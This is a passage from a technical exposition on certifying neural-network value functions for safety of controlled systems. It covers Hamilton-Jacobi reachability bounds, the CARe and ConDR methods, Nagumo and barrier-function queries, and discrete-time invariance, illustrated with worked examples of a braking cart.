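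Every state with W > 0 therefore has V > 0 and is safe. This holds even if the disturbance sees the current control, because u worked against every d. The controller switches only at the end of each step, so the argument also doesn't depend on how a controller behaves when its best input jumps between limits.

This is a case of the comparison principle, under which every subsolution lies at or below the solution. The general theorem uses the viscosity conditions and allows functions with kinks. Jang and Xiao add that, without a disturbance, V is the supremum of all subsolutions wherever V ≥ 0. In principle, then, restricting the search to subsolutions excludes no safe state with V > 0, although a particular network may be too small to approximate V closely.

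### Bounding V from above

A lower bound proves that states labelled safe are safe, but we need an upper bound to show how many safe states the network wrongly labels unsafe. A supersolution W gives this bound if W(0, x) ≥ g(x) and, at every state and every τ > 0, either W ≥ g or ∂W/∂τ ≥ H. The disturbance can then keep W from rising along the trajectory until W ≥ g, which happens at τ = 0 at the latest. At that moment g is no larger than W was at the start, so V ≤ W.

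The negation of this condition gives the players' inputs different quantifiers:

| | Lower bound (W ≤ V) | Upper bound (W ≥ V) |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | States labelled safe are safe | States labelled unsafe are unsafe |
| Counterexample | For every u, some d makes R < 0 | W < g, and some u makes R > 0 for every d |
| Input that the solver can choose freely | d | u |
| Corners that can be left out | Control corners | Disturbance corners |

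In the upper-bound query, the control is an ordinary unknown and the disturbance is universally quantified. The simplifications used for the lower bound are unsound here. A polygon that replaces a disc of controls must now contain the disc, and one that replaces a disc of disturbances must lie inside that disc. In a mixed-integer program, the absolute values from the control need binary variables, but those from the disturbance do not.

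A two-sided bound on the residual combines both queries, so it needs the exact Hamiltonian or two approximations, one above it and one below. An approximation that is sound for the lower bound could hide violations of the upper bound. The closed form of the Hamiltonian for box limits on the inputs is exact, so Air3D would allow a two-sided bound.

### A residual of zero almost everywhere

Consider a vehicle that drifts towards a long wall at speed 1 and can move only sideways:

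x1' = −1, x2' = u, with |u| ≤ 1 and g = x1.

Sideways motion does not help, so V = x1 − τ. Now take

W = x1 − min{τ, |x2|}.

W starts at g and never exceeds it. Where |x2| > τ, both ∂W/∂τ and H are −1. Where |x2| < τ, the gradient is (1, −1) or (1, 1), the control's term cancels the drift, and both are 0. So the variational inequality holds exactly at every point where W has a gradient. But at x2 = 0, W equals x1 for every τ, so it gives a safe value to a vehicle that will certainly hit the wall. A controller that follows W steers the vehicle to the line x2 = 0 and keeps it there until it crashes.

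Jang and Xiao prove that, without a disturbance, a Lipschitz function lies at or above V if it has the right initial values and satisfies the variational inequality almost everywhere. Random samples almost never land on a kink, so such a function can have zero training loss even when it differs from V. The proof relies on H being convex in the gradient. A disturbance removes this convexity, and the function can then lie above or below V.

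A smooth network has to round off the kink, so its derivative in x2 passes through zero somewhere near x2 = 0. There H is −1 and ∂W/∂τ is about 0, so the violation is large but confined to a narrow strip. A solver has to cover this strip, which samples can miss.

Functions with real kinks need another query. Suppose that W is the smaller of two smooth pieces near some state, with gradients p_a and p_b and time derivatives q_a and q_b. Where the pieces are equal, the viscosity condition requires

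λ·q_a + (1 − λ)·q_b ≤ H(x, λ·p_a + (1 − λ)·p_b) for every λ between 0 and 1.

The solver can treat λ as another unknown when it searches for a violation. In the example, λ = 1/2 at x2 = 0 gives the gradient (1, 0), for which H = −1, so the false candidate fails the check.

### CARe: a two-sided bound with a proof

Solanki and colleagues designed CARe to certify a residual from both sides. With τ = T − t in place of their clock time t, the solver looks for

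- an x in X with |W(0, x) − g(x)| > ε1, or
- an x in X and a τ in [0, T] with |∂W/∂τ − min{0, H(x, ∇W)}| > ε2.

They run the separate parts in parallel and stop as soon as one finds a counterexample. If none does, then

|W(τ, x) − V(τ, x)| ≤ ε1 + ε2·τ,

which is their ε1 + ε2(T − t).

The comparison principle gives a short derivation. Subtracting ε1 + ε2·τ from W leaves the gradient, and therefore H, unchanged and lowers the time derivative by ε2. The new function starts at or below g, and its time derivative is at most min{0, H}, so it is a subsolution and lies below V. Adding the same amount to W gives a function above V. Solanki and colleagues give a longer derivation using two auxiliary games, in which the payoff gains or loses ε2 for every second before the closest approach.

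States with W > ε1 + ε2·τ are therefore safe, those with W ≤ −(ε1 + ε2·τ) are unsafe, and those in between are undecided. The undecided band widens linearly with the time horizon.

In their double-integrator test, the researchers sought the states the system can reach over one second from an initial disc, with g = x1² + x2² − 0.5. A polynomial layer in front of the 16 sine units supplied the squares of the inputs, which helps a network this small represent a quadratic g. Because the bound depends on the worst residual, not the average, the training loss also penalised the largest error in each batch. The researchers set ε1 = 0.05·ε and ε2 = 0.95·ε, so that the total error at τ = 1 is ε.

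| Round | ε | Training (s) | Solver (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 837 | 1,367 | Certified |
| 2 | 0.27 | None | 22 | Counterexample |
| 3 | 0.27 | 181 | 2,735 | Certified |
| 4 | 0.243 | None | 5,537 | Certified |
| 5 | 0.2187 | None | 237 | Counterexample |

Retraining for round 3 drew 10% of its samples from near the counterexample. Rounds 3 and 4 used the same network, and tightening the tolerance by a tenth doubled the solver's time. After round 5, further training could not bring even the sampled loss below 0.2187.

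The certified error of 0.243 is about half the magnitude of g's lowest value, −0.5, which occurs at the centre of the disc. The initial disc has a radius of 0.71. Shifting its boundary value by 0.243 in either direction gives an outer radius of 0.86 and an inner radius of 0.51, so the outer disc has almost three times the area of the inner one. A caption in the paper gives the initial radius as 0.25. With that radius, the lowest value of g would be about −0.06, and even a perfectly accurate network could not certify any state as reachable with this error bound.

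The theorem allows a disturbance, but the paper reports no tube verified by CARe for a system with an adversary. The certified example has no disturbance, and the paper gives no certified bound for the evader-pursuer scenario in the accompanying toolbox.

The small network reflects the limits of dReal more than those of two-sided bounds. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) uses α,β-CROWN to bound residuals for an inverted pendulum with two state variables. For a network with one layer of 800 units, this took 654 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, and the residual was at most 0.014% of the running cost. The problem is easier in other respects, because the equation has no time variable or disturbance and the control is unlimited with a quadratic cost, so the Hamiltonian is smooth, with no absolute values.

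### ConDR: a one-sided target without a proof

Givens and colleagues train towards a problem with a safety margin ε:

max{∂W/∂τ − H + ε, W − g} = 0, with W(0, x) = g(x).

Let V_ε be its exact solution. They prove that

V − ε·τ ≤ V_ε ≤ V.

The right-hand inequality holds because V_ε is a subsolution of the original problem with margin ε. The left-hand inequality holds because V − ε·τ is a subsolution of the shifted problem. V_ε therefore classifies every unsafe state as unsafe, and any safe state it misclassifies has V ≤ ε·τ.

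The shift also gives a solver a margin of ε everywhere, which the exact V lacks, because subtracting ε·τ lowers the time derivative by ε and leaves the gradient unchanged.

Penalising only residuals above −ε does not work, because a network can avoid the penalty by marking every state as unsafe, which happened in an ablation on Air3D. Givens and colleagues add a term that penalises the smaller of |∂W/∂τ − H + ε| and g − W, so that one branch has to be tight. A third term, with a small weight, raises residuals that are far below −ε.

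A trained network still violates ∂W/∂τ − H ≤ 0 at some states. If the violation is at most δ everywhere, then W − δ·τ is a subsolution, and the set where W ≤ δT contains the whole unsafe tube. DeepReach needs the larger threshold δ(T + 1) because its network can also violate the obstacle branch.

Givens and colleagues tested four systems with T = 1, using ε = 0.085 for the quadrotor and ε = 0.02 for the others. Each cell below lists the DeepReach figure first and the ConDR figure second.

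| System | Adversary | Samples violating a subsolution condition | Estimated δ | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | Yes | 25%, 1% | 0.018, 0.004 | 8.3%, 4.7% |
| Air6D | Yes | 52%, 3% | 0.056, 0.033 | 11.8%, 9.6% |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables | No | 49%, 3% | 0.083, 0.054 | 12.6%, 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | No | 49%, 3% | 0.231, 0.158 | 8.1%, 5.2% |

The collision figures come from starting states that may already be unsafe. The ConDR controller had no collisions in Air3D when it started from states that a grid solution confirms as safe and faced a pursuer that always turns towards the evader. DeepReach had a 4.6% collision rate in the same test. ConDR still collided in 7.8% of Air6D runs from safe states against a learned adversary.

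ConDR's learned value was at or below the true value at 96% of Air3D states and 99% of Air6D states, compared with 66% and 47% for DeepReach. Its corrected tube for Air3D is only slightly larger than the exact tube, filling 9.7% of the state space compared with 8.6%.

The values of δ are estimates from samples. Givens and colleagues drew 200,000 random pairs of state and time and took the violation at rank 198,137. With 99.9% confidence, the violation is below that value on 99% of the region, but their theorem needs the bound to hold on the whole region. In 13 dimensions, a box that fills 1% of the volume spans 70% of the range along every axis, so a trajectory could spend its whole time in the remaining 1%.

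The correction also assumes that W has a continuous gradient. With three vehicles, g is naturally the smallest of the three pairwise distances, minus the collision distance, so W has the kind of kink that requires the extra query with λ.

Jang and Xiao also train from one side, with a loss that rewards the network for labelling more states as safe and penalises violations of the differential branch. In nine settings with a simple car and no disturbance, they found no collisions and, within the accuracy of their grid, no unsafe state labelled as safe. The network labelled at least 96.7% of the safe set as safe. With DeepReach, retrained for 10 to 48 minutes on each scene, the car still collided in 0.2% to 0.7% of runs. Jang and Xiao claim no formal guarantee and leave verification to future work. ConDR's networks have three layers of 512 sine units, far more than the 16 units for which dReal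 needed an hour and a half.

### When trajectories leave the region

CARe and ConDR state their theorems for all of space, but a solver checks the conditions only on a bounded region X. The proof that W ≤ V applies the differential condition at each point along a trajectory, so it does not hold if the trajectory leaves X.

For the cart with a second wall at x1 = 4, the danger function g is the smaller of x1 and 4 − x1. Let X contain positions from 0 to 2 and velocities from −3 to 3, let T = 1, and let the candidate W be the exact value function for the first wall alone. On X, g equals x1, so W has the right initial values and zero residual, and CARe's formulas would have no solution for any positive ε1 and ε2. But a cart that starts at x1 = 1.9 with velocity 3 reaches the second wall within 0.75 seconds even under full braking. At that starting state, W is 1.9 and V is −0.65, so the true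 error is 2.55 even though the certified error is practically zero.

The missing condition concerns the sides of X. Wherever a trajectory can leave X from a state with W > 0, we need a separate proof that the state is safe for the remaining time. There are several ways to provide one.

Requiring W ≤ 0 on all sides of X at all times prevents trajectories that start with W > 0 from leaving X, because the controller can keep W from falling. The solver checks this condition by searching for a τ and an x on a side with W > 0. Liu imposes a similar condition on his stationary problem, where the certified level set must not touch the edge of the region. A designer can also build the condition into the network by replacing g with the smaller of g and the distance to the nearest side. Leaving X then counts as a crash, so the network has to label many safe states as unsafe, such as those of two aircraft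 flying apart.

The certificate can be restricted to states that cannot leave X within time τ. If coordinate i changes at a rate of at most M_i within X, any state farther than M_i·τ from the sides in every coordinate qualifies. The cart's position changes at up to 3 per second, so the proof covers positions up to 0.5 with τ = 0.5 and none with τ = 1. (The side at x1 = 0 needs no allowance, since W ≤ 0 there.) To certify a given box, the solver must therefore check a larger one, and in many dimensions the extra volume adds a lot of computation.

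X should be large enough that two aircraft whose relative position leaves it cannot collide in the time left. In Air3D with speeds of 0.75, the distance between the aircraft shrinks by at most 1.5 per second, and they collide at a distance of 0.25. With at most one second left, it is enough for X to contain all relative positions up to slightly more than 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, and the proof then needs no extra query. X should be a disc rather than a square, because when the evader turns, the pursuer's relative position rotates at up to 3 radians per second. This rotation can carry the pursuer out through a side of a square but not out of a disc, since it does not change the distance between the aircraft.

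Jang and Xiao prove a general version for vehicles among obstacles. Capping g at a constant c > 0 does not change which states are safe. With the cap, if the vehicle's speed is at most v, obstacles farther away than v·τ + c have no effect on the value. They use this to train on small scenes and run the network on scenes 6.5 times as large. A solver could use the same distance bound to limit the region a proof has to cover.

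Headings cause a similar problem because −π and π are the same heading, but a network that takes x3 as a plain number can give them different values. W can therefore drop when a trajectory crosses from π to −π, and the differential query does not detect this. Using sin x3 and cos x3 as inputs instead of x3 ensures that both angles get the same value.

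## Queries for invariant sets

A proof about a tube covers only a fixed time, but some machines have to stay safe indefinitely. For example, the cart at x1 = 0.8, x2 = −1 has value 0.8 − 1 + 0.25 = 0.05 with one second left, so the controller can keep it off the wall for that second. At the end of the second, the cart is 0.05 from the wall and moving towards it at speed 0.5, and it needs a distance of 0.25 to stop. With unlimited time the value is −0.2, and the cart hits the wall after 1.11 seconds under best play by both sides.

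The query for certifying a robust control invariant set omits the time remaining, so the candidate W(x) depends only on the state. Fixing the time remaining in a tube's value function does not produce a valid candidate. For example, at τ = 1 the cart's exact value is x1 + x2 + 0.25 when it moves towards the wall faster than 0.5. At (0.75, −1) this value is 0 and H = −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the adversary can push the cart out of the set that the fixed-time function marks as safe.

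### What happens to V as the horizon grows

De Doná and Lévine (2013), in *On Barriers in State and Input Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, study systems without a disturbance. They show that the set of states that can stay safe for a time T shrinks as T grows, and that the states that can stay safe forever are those in all of these sets. In the earlier system x' = x + u, with |u| ≤ 1 and g = 2 − x, the controller can keep x below 2 for time T from any start below 1 + e^(−T), which is 1.37 for one second and 1.05 for three. As T goes to infinity, only the states x ≤ 1 remain.

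The limiting value function can be discontinuous, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. In this example, V is 2 − x for x ≤ 1, so it equals 1 at x = 1. From any start above 1, x grows without limit, so V is minus infinity. No continuous network can match that jump, but the linear function W = 1 − x is nonnegative on exactly the same set as V.

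Solving the HJI condition is also less informative without time. Setting ∂V/∂τ = 0 in the variational inequality gives

max{−H(x, p), V − g(x)} = 0.

Every constant c below g throughout the region solves this, because its gradient is zero and so is H. A residual of zero therefore no longer identifies V. This does not matter for a safety proof, which only needs W to mark a set that the controller can keep the state inside despite the disturbance.

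### Nagumo's condition

Let S be the set where W(x) ≥ 0. (The states with W = 0 change sides here, because the theorem below concerns closed sets.) Two queries must have no solution:

- Separation: an x with W(x) ≥ 0 and g(x) ≤ 0.
- Boundary: an x with W(x) = 0 and H(x, ∇W) < 0.

The boundary query comes from a theorem by Mitio Nagumo. In the version Wang and colleagues give for controlled systems, a closed set is control invariant exactly when, at every boundary point, some control gives a velocity that points into the set or along its edge. With a disturbance d, a single control at each point must do this for every value of d. W changes along the motion at the rate p · f, so the requirement becomes H ≥ 0 wherever W = 0.

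This last step requires W to have a continuous gradient that is nonzero where W = 0. For the cart, W = x1³ has the same sign as x1, so it labels every cart in front of the wall as safe. Its gradient, (3·x1², 0), is zero at x1 = 0, so H is 0 on the whole boundary and the boundary query does not detect the error. The solver can rule this out by searching for an x with W(x) = 0 and ∇W(x) = 0 and finding none. Alternatively, it can prove that H is strictly positive on the boundary, since H is 0 wherever the gradient is 0.

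For the theorem to apply, Agrawal and Panagou also require that the system under the chosen control have exactly one trajectory from each starting state. Suppose x' = u, S is the set x ≤ 0, and the controller sets u = 2√x for positive x and u = 0 otherwise. The velocity at x = 0 is 0, which satisfies the boundary condition. But x = 0 and x = t² are both trajectories from that state, and the second leaves S immediately. A Lipschitz continuous controller prevents this. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a common type of controller, which solves a small optimisation problem at each state, is Lipschitz continuous.

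A margin in the boundary condition helps when the controller is discontinuous. For tubes, a controller that holds each input for a short time loses at most ηT over the horizon, but that bound is useless when T is infinite. If H ≥ m > 0 on a bounded boundary, H is also positive in a thin layer just inside it. A controller that updates often enough then makes W increase whenever the state is in that layer, so the state never leaves the set.

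### The cautious cart

The candidate

W = x1 − 1.25·x2² when x2 < 0, and W = x1 otherwise,

claims that a cart needs 1.25 times its true stopping distance. For x2 < 0 its gradient is (1, −2.5·x2), so H = x2 + 1.25|x2| = 0.25|x2|. For x2 ≥ 0, H = x2. Neither is ever negative, so the boundary query has no solution. A constant control of u = 0.9 satisfies the condition everywhere, so the controller does not have to jump.

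The separation query has solutions at x1 = 0 with x2 ≥ 0, where the cart touches the wall. Subtracting 0.01 from W removes them without changing H. The set then certifies a cart at speed 1 as safe at distances of 1.26 or more from the wall, while the true limit is 1.

One weakness remains. At x2 = 0 the Hamiltonian is exactly 0, so a δ-complete solver can keep returning "δ-sat" there. Moving the parabola along the velocity axis fixes this:

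W = x1 − 0.01 − 1.25·(x2 − 0.1)² when x2 < 0.1, and W = x1 − 0.01 otherwise.

For x2 < 0.1, H is now 0.125 − 0.25·x2, which exceeds 0.1, and for larger x2 it is x2. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 at every state, but a cart at speed 1 needs 1.52 instead of 1.26.

The algebra above covers all of the cart's unbounded set, but a solver works on a bounded region, so S has to fit inside that region, for the same reason as with tubes. It also makes sense to check that S is not empty, because a network that outputs −1 everywhere passes both queries without certifying any state.

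### Exact verification of ReLU barrier functions

For ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues solve the boundary query exactly, with control limits in the form Au ≤ c. Inside a region where the set of active units is constant, the gradient p is constant too. A state on the boundary is a counterexample if no u satisfies both

p · f0 + (Gᵀp) · u ≥ 0 and Au ≤ c.

When at least one control is permitted, the duality used earlier for polytopes makes this equivalent to the existence of a λ ≥ 0 with

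Aᵀλ = Gᵀp and p · f0 + λ · c < 0.

The solver searches for x and λ together, with x on the surface W = 0. Zhang and colleagues do not include a disturbance. If a disturbance d enters in a separate term, adding b · d to the left-hand side, with d as another unknown, accounts for it.

A network with two ReLU units can serve as a barrier function for the cart at speeds up to 1:

W = x1 − max(0, −x2) − max(0, −x2 − 0.5).

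The x1 term passes through unchanged. For speeds between 0.5 and 1 towards the wall, the gradient is (1, 2). The limits u ≤ 1 and −u ≤ 1 have multipliers λ1 and λ2 with λ1 − λ2 = 2, so the smallest λ · c is 2. With d = −0.5, the left-hand side is x2 + 2 − 1, which is negative only when x2 is below −1, so this region contains no counterexample. For speeds below 0.5, the gradient is (1, 1), and the same calculation gives x2 + 0.5, which is not negative there either.

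Where regions meet, W has a kink and its gradient is not defined. Zhang and colleagues use a generalisation of Nagumo's theorem here. Each such state must have at least one adjoining region and one control that moves the state into that region, or along its edge, without decreasing W. In the cart's network, u = 1 meets this condition at x2 = −0.5 because the cart slows down and moves into the slower region, where the rate of change of W is 0 at worst. A counterexample is a state at which every adjoining region fails the condition, so the query has a separate set of multipliers for each region, and all of them must exist at the same x.

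A disturbance complicates the kinks, because different values of d may push the state into different regions. A simpler sufficient condition at a kink is that a single control keeps W from decreasing for every d and under the gradient of every adjoining region. Zhang and colleagues mention the disturbance-free version of this condition as a shortcut.

Restricting the search to the boundary W = 0 greatly reduces the work. To find the regions that touch this boundary, the method divides the state space into boxes, computes bounds on W in each box, and keeps only the boxes where the bounds allow W = 0. In the two-variable example with one layer of 1,024 units, only 548 regions touched the boundary, and their nonlinear programs took less than a second of the 108-second total. The saving is smaller in higher dimensions. With one layer of 128 units, the boundary crossed 65 regions in the two-variable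 example and 5,695 in the three-variable aircraft example.

The separation query, however, must search the whole set. A network that outputs 1 everywhere has no boundary, so a search restricted to W = 0 finds no counterexample, even if the region is full of obstacles. Zhang and colleagues state the separation condition for the whole set, but the test they derive for each region looks for unsafe states only where W = 0, so it can miss an obstacle that lies entirely inside S.

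### The barrier form

The control barrier condition from earlier, with a linear function α, asks for more than Nagumo's condition:

H(x, ∇W) + γ·W(x) ≥ 0 wherever W(x) ≥ 0,

for some γ > 0 that the user chooses. The counterexample query looks for an x with W(x) ≥ 0 and H + γW < 0. At W = 0 this is the boundary condition. Further inside, W may fall, but no faster than the rate γW.

As long as W is positive, the controller can keep W's rate of change at or above −γW. W is then at least W(0)·e^(−γt) after time t, so it never reaches 0. This argument does not use the gradient at the boundary, so every state with W > 0 is safe even if the gradient vanishes at W = 0. The false candidate x1³ fails the test because H + γW is 3·x1²·x2 + γ·x1³, which is negative for any cart close to the wall and moving toward it. The barrier theorem of Wang and colleagues also covers starts at W = 0 and nonlinear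 functions α, but it requires a nonzero gradient unless the condition also holds on a slightly larger set.

A valid invariant set can pass or fail the barrier query depending on γ. The system x' = x − x³ has no inputs, and a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there. With W = 1 − x², the rate of W is −2x²·W. The boundary query finds no counterexample. The barrier query finds none if γ is at least 2, but with γ = 1 it returns counterexamples such as x = 0.9. A very large γ makes the condition weak inside S except near W = 0, where the query becomes as delicate as the boundary query.

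| | Boundary form | Barrier form |
|---|---|---|
| Search region | The surface W = 0 | The whole set W ≥ 0 |
| Counterexample | H < 0 | H + γW < 0 |
| Choice left to the user | None | γ |
| Gradient of zero at W = 0 | Needs its own query | Harmless for states with W > 0 |
| If the condition fails by up to ε | No guarantee | W stays above −ε/γ |

The boundary query has the smaller search region. A six-dimensional region with 20 cells along each axis contains 64 million cells, and a flat surface across it passes through about 3.2 million. But the equality W = 0 is hard for numerical solvers to handle, so they loosen it to a thin layer around the surface. A solver that enforces it too strictly could miss a violation.

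The last row of the table is the main reason to prefer the barrier form. Suppose the solver proves only that H + γW ≥ −ε. The rate of W is then at least −γ·(W + ε/γ), so W + ε/γ shrinks at most exponentially. Starting from W ≥ 0, W therefore never falls below −ε/γ, however long the system runs. This bound requires the solver to check the condition down to W = −ε/γ and the separation query to cover the same enlarged set. The earlier allowance of 10^-6 per second, which could add up to 0.0036 in an hour, lowers W below zero by at most 10^-6 in total when γ is 1. In the boundary form, a shortfall of any size leaves no guarantee, because the state can cross the surface and the query doesn't cover the states on the other side.

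### Control barrier-value functions

The exact value function for unlimited time has H ≥ 0 wherever its gradient exists, so it satisfies the barrier condition there for every γ. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, point this out and also build γ into the value itself. In the convention used here, their function is

B(τ, x) = inf over β, sup over u, of the smallest e^(γs)·g(x(s)) for s between 0 and τ.

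The factor e^(γs) makes later approaches to the unsafe set count for less, as long as g remains positive. Since the factor is never negative or zero, it cannot change a sign, and B marks the same states as safe for every γ. With γ = 0, B is the ordinary V. The cart's values show the effect:

| State and time remaining | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, −1), unlimited | 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
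| (0.8, −1), one second | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| (0.8, −1), unlimited | −0.2 | −0.57 | −1.78 |

The bottom two rows have opposite signs at every γ, so a tube still differs from an invariant set. A positive B at τ = 1 guarantees safety for one second.

Choi and colleagues prove that B is the unique viscosity solution of

max{∂B/∂τ − H(x, ∇B) − γB, B − g(x)} = 0, with B(0, x) = g(x).

For a candidate W(τ, x), the differential query searches for an x and a τ with ∂W/∂τ > H + γW. This is the tube query with the extra term γW, and the input terms reduce to extreme values as before. Where W is positive, the extra term relaxes the condition, so a trained network has more room for error well inside the safe set. If W does not depend on time, the condition becomes the barrier form.

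The γ term also makes the controller less restrictive. A controller that must never let V fall has to brake fully whenever the cart moves towards the wall, even from 100 metres away. With the exact V for unlimited time and γ = 0.1, a cart at (100, −1) may use any control, but at (1.5, −1) it must use u ≥ 0.975.

In one of Choi and colleagues' tests, a double integrator with a disturbance on its position started 3 units from the origin and tried to reach a target point. It succeeded with γ = 0.5 but not with smaller values. In another test, a car with fixed speed had to reach a goal among obstacles. A controller based on B reached the goal within the time horizon. A controller that used the infinite-horizon value function as a barrier function stayed safe but never reached the goal, because it had to remain able to avoid the obstacles forever. Choi and colleagues computed these functions with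 standard grid methods and did not verify a neural network.

### Discounted values and the certified 0.1

The stationary HJI condition has many solutions, so a small residual does not bound the distance to V. Adding a discount makes the solution unique. In their 2026 work on reinforcement learning, Solanki and colleagues use a running cost h that is negative inside a target set and zero elsewhere. Their value W_λ is the lowest total cost the control can achieve, with the cost at time s weighted by e^(−λs). W_λ is negative exactly at the states from which the control can reach the target.

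Their control therefore seeks the target, and the problem has no disturbance. Translated to the safety game, with the target as the unsafe set, their input plays the adversary's part and nobody defends. The stationary equation is

λW = h + min over u of p · f.

A constant c now solves the equation outside the target only if c = 0. Solanki and colleagues give two ways to bound the error of a learned W using a certified residual.

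**Bellman residual.** W should stay the same when it is recomputed by running the system for a short step σ under the best control and adding the discounted value at the end. This update multiplies the largest gap between any two functions by at most e^(−λσ), so if it changes W by at most ς anywhere, W is within ς/(1 − e^(−λσ)) of the true value. With λ = 1 and the training step of σ = 0.05, the error can be as large as 20.5 times the residual. The solver also has to reason about a differential equation over the step, during which no control may take the state out of the checked region.

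If W's residual in the differential equation is at most ε and its error in the initial values is at most ε0, then its overall error is at most the larger of ε/λ and ε0. Unlike CARe's bound, this one does not grow with time. The stationary case has no initial values, so Solanki and colleagues instead require a bound on the mismatch at the boundary of the region.

They used the equation residual in their experiment, on a double integrator with |u| ≤ 1 and λ = 1. The target consists of positions within 0.5 of the origin, where h = −(0.5 − |x1|). With the minimum taken over the two endpoints of u, the residual is

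λW − h − min{p1·x2 − p2, p1·x2 + p2}.

Solanki and colleagues trained their network, which has two layers of 40 sine units, for 100,000 iterations. It learned W by reinforcement learning with an added penalty on this residual. They then exported it as one exact formula for dReal, which certified the earlier bound of 0.1 on the box from −2.5 to 2.5. The network differed from a separate numerical solution by about 0.01, mostly near the switching curve and the edges of the region.

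With λ = 1, a residual of 0.1 would mean a value error of at most 0.1, provided the mismatch at the edges of the box is also at most 0.1. Solanki and colleagues report no bound for the edges, which matter because many of the best trajectories leave the box. For example, a vehicle at position 2 moving outwards at speed 2 reaches position 4 before it can turn back, so its true value depends on states the solver never checked.

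Even with the edges settled, the bound gives little information about the set. The cost is never positive, so the true value is at most 0, and a network W within 0.1 of it is at most 0.1. By Solanki and colleagues' theorem, every state that can reach the target has W ≤ 0.1, but so does every other state in the box, so the outer set excludes nothing. Tightening the tolerance does not help, because states that cannot reach the target have a true value of exactly 0, and no positive tolerance separates them from states with slightly negative values.

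The theorem's other half, which is more useful, guarantees that any state with W < −0.1 can reach the target. The lowest possible value is −0.5, for a vehicle that stays at the origin forever, and a state that needs time t to reach the target has a value of at least −0.5·e^(−t). Even a perfect network could therefore certify only states that reach the target within about 1.6 seconds. A smaller discount rate λ would extend this time to 1.6/λ seconds, if training could still achieve a residual of 0.1.

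A safety proof needs the outer set because it has to show that the adversary cannot reach the target from a given state. The cart's value function V is positive at safe states, which leaves room for some approximation error. At (1.5, −1), V is 0.5, so a network with a proven error bound of 0.1 would still be enough to certify the cart as safe.

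## Discrete-time steps and controllers fixed in advance

A computer controls a machine in steps: it reads the state, picks an input and holds it until the next reading. Engineers often model such a system as a rule that maps one state to the next, so f(x, u, d) now stands for the next state instead of a rate of change. A candidate W(x) marks a robust control invariant set if g is positive on the whole set W ≥ 0 and

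for all x with W(x) ≥ 0, there is a u in U such that, for all d in D, W(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0.

The discrete-time condition replaces the boundary condition for continuous time. It contains no gradient, so kinks in W cause no problems, and a mixed-integer program can encode it by evaluating the network at x and again at the next state. But the search must cover the whole set, because a single step can take a state from well inside the set to outside it.

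### The best control can lie between the limits

In continuous time, the rate p · f is affine in u when the dynamics are control-affine, so a corner of U is always optimal. In discrete time, W is evaluated at the next state, which depends on u. Because W is nonlinear, the optimal u need not be at a corner, even when the next state is affine in u.

Take V(x) = 0.25 − |x|, with next state x + u and u in [−1, 1]. At x = 0, the corners u = −1 and u = 1 both lead to a state where V = −0.75, while u = 0 keeps the state at 0, where V = 0.25. V is valid because u = 0 works at every state in the set where V ≥ 0. A query that tries only the corners rejects every state in that set, because a step of length 1 always lands at least 0.75 from the origin.

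As with missing corners, leaving out interior controls only causes false alarms, but leaving out interior disturbances can lead the solver to certify a false claim. Suppose the unsafe set is |x| ≤ 0.25, W = |x| − 0.25, and the next state equals the disturbance d, which lies in [−1, 1]. Both corners, d = ±1, lead to safe states, so a query restricted to them finds no counterexample, even though d = 0 puts the next state in the middle of the unsafe set.

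Checking the corners of D is still enough if the next state is affine in d and the set W ≥ 0 is convex, because every other disturbance leads to a convex combination of the corner states. For the control, the same argument needs the set W < 0 to be convex. Both sets are convex only when W ≥ 0 is a half-space, and for a trained network usually neither is. The duality trick for polytopes, which replaced "every control fails" with one list of multipliers, is unavailable for the same reason.

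Short steps reduce the problem. If the next state is x + Δu, the function V = 0.25 − |x| passes the corner query for any Δ up to 0.25. More generally, if the gradient of W changes by at most M per unit of distance and the state moves by at most s in a step, the best corner's value is within M·s² of the best control's value.

A discrete-time proof covers only the model's time steps. A vehicle that moves from 0.5 to −0.5 in one step satisfies the condition at both ends but passes through the unsafe set in between. An engineer can rule this out by enlarging the unsafe set by the greatest distance the vehicle can travel in one step.

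### Substituting a fixed policy

The common remedy is to choose a policy u = π(x) before the proof starts. The quantifier over u disappears, and the counterexample query becomes:

find x and d such that W(x) ≥ 0 and W(f(x, π(x), d)) < 0.

Both unknowns are free variables, so this is an ordinary query, and it doesn't require the dynamics to be affine in either input. The same substitution works in continuous time, where the solver searches for an x and a d with p · f(x, π(x), d) < 0.

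If the query has no solution, the set is valid, because π(x) is a control that works at every state. This requires π(x) to lie in U, which the designer can ensure by clipping the policy's output. But a counterexample may result from a poor policy even when the set is valid. Suppose the cart always brakes at u = 0.5, and the candidate V is the exact continuous-time value function, x1 − x2² for x2 < 0. Its rate of change is x2 − 2·x2·(0.5 + d). At d = −0.5 the disturbance cancels the braking and the rate is x2, which is negative, so every state in which the cart is heading for the wall is a counterexample. V is still valid, because full braking keeps the rate at 0 or above.

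The policy therefore limits what a proof can certify. From a speed of 1, a cart that brakes at 0.75 needs a distance of 2 to stop, and one that brakes at 0.9 needs 1.25. Full braking stops it in 1, the shortest possible distance. If a trainer adds counterexamples from a weak policy to the training data, W shrinks to fit that policy.

Discretisation can also invalidate a value function that is correct in continuous time. Suppose the cart's position changes by Δ·x2 and its velocity by Δ·(u + d) in each step. Under full braking and the worst disturbance, x1 − x2² then falls by 0.25·Δ² per step, because the cart keeps its starting speed throughout each step. With Δ = 0.1, the cart needs a distance of 1.05 instead of 1 to stop from speed 1.

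### Yang and colleagues' framework

Yang and colleagues fix the policy from the outset. Their systems have no disturbance, and their value function is the smallest g along the trajectory that the policy produces. (They write safe states as V ≤ 0, so the formulas below reverse their signs.) It satisfies

V(x) = min{g(x), V(f(x, π(x)))}.

Iterating this equation doesn't reliably converge, so they train a network W on a discounted version:

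V(x) = (1 − γ)·g(x) + γ·min{g(x), V(f(x, π(x)))}, with γ = 0.9.

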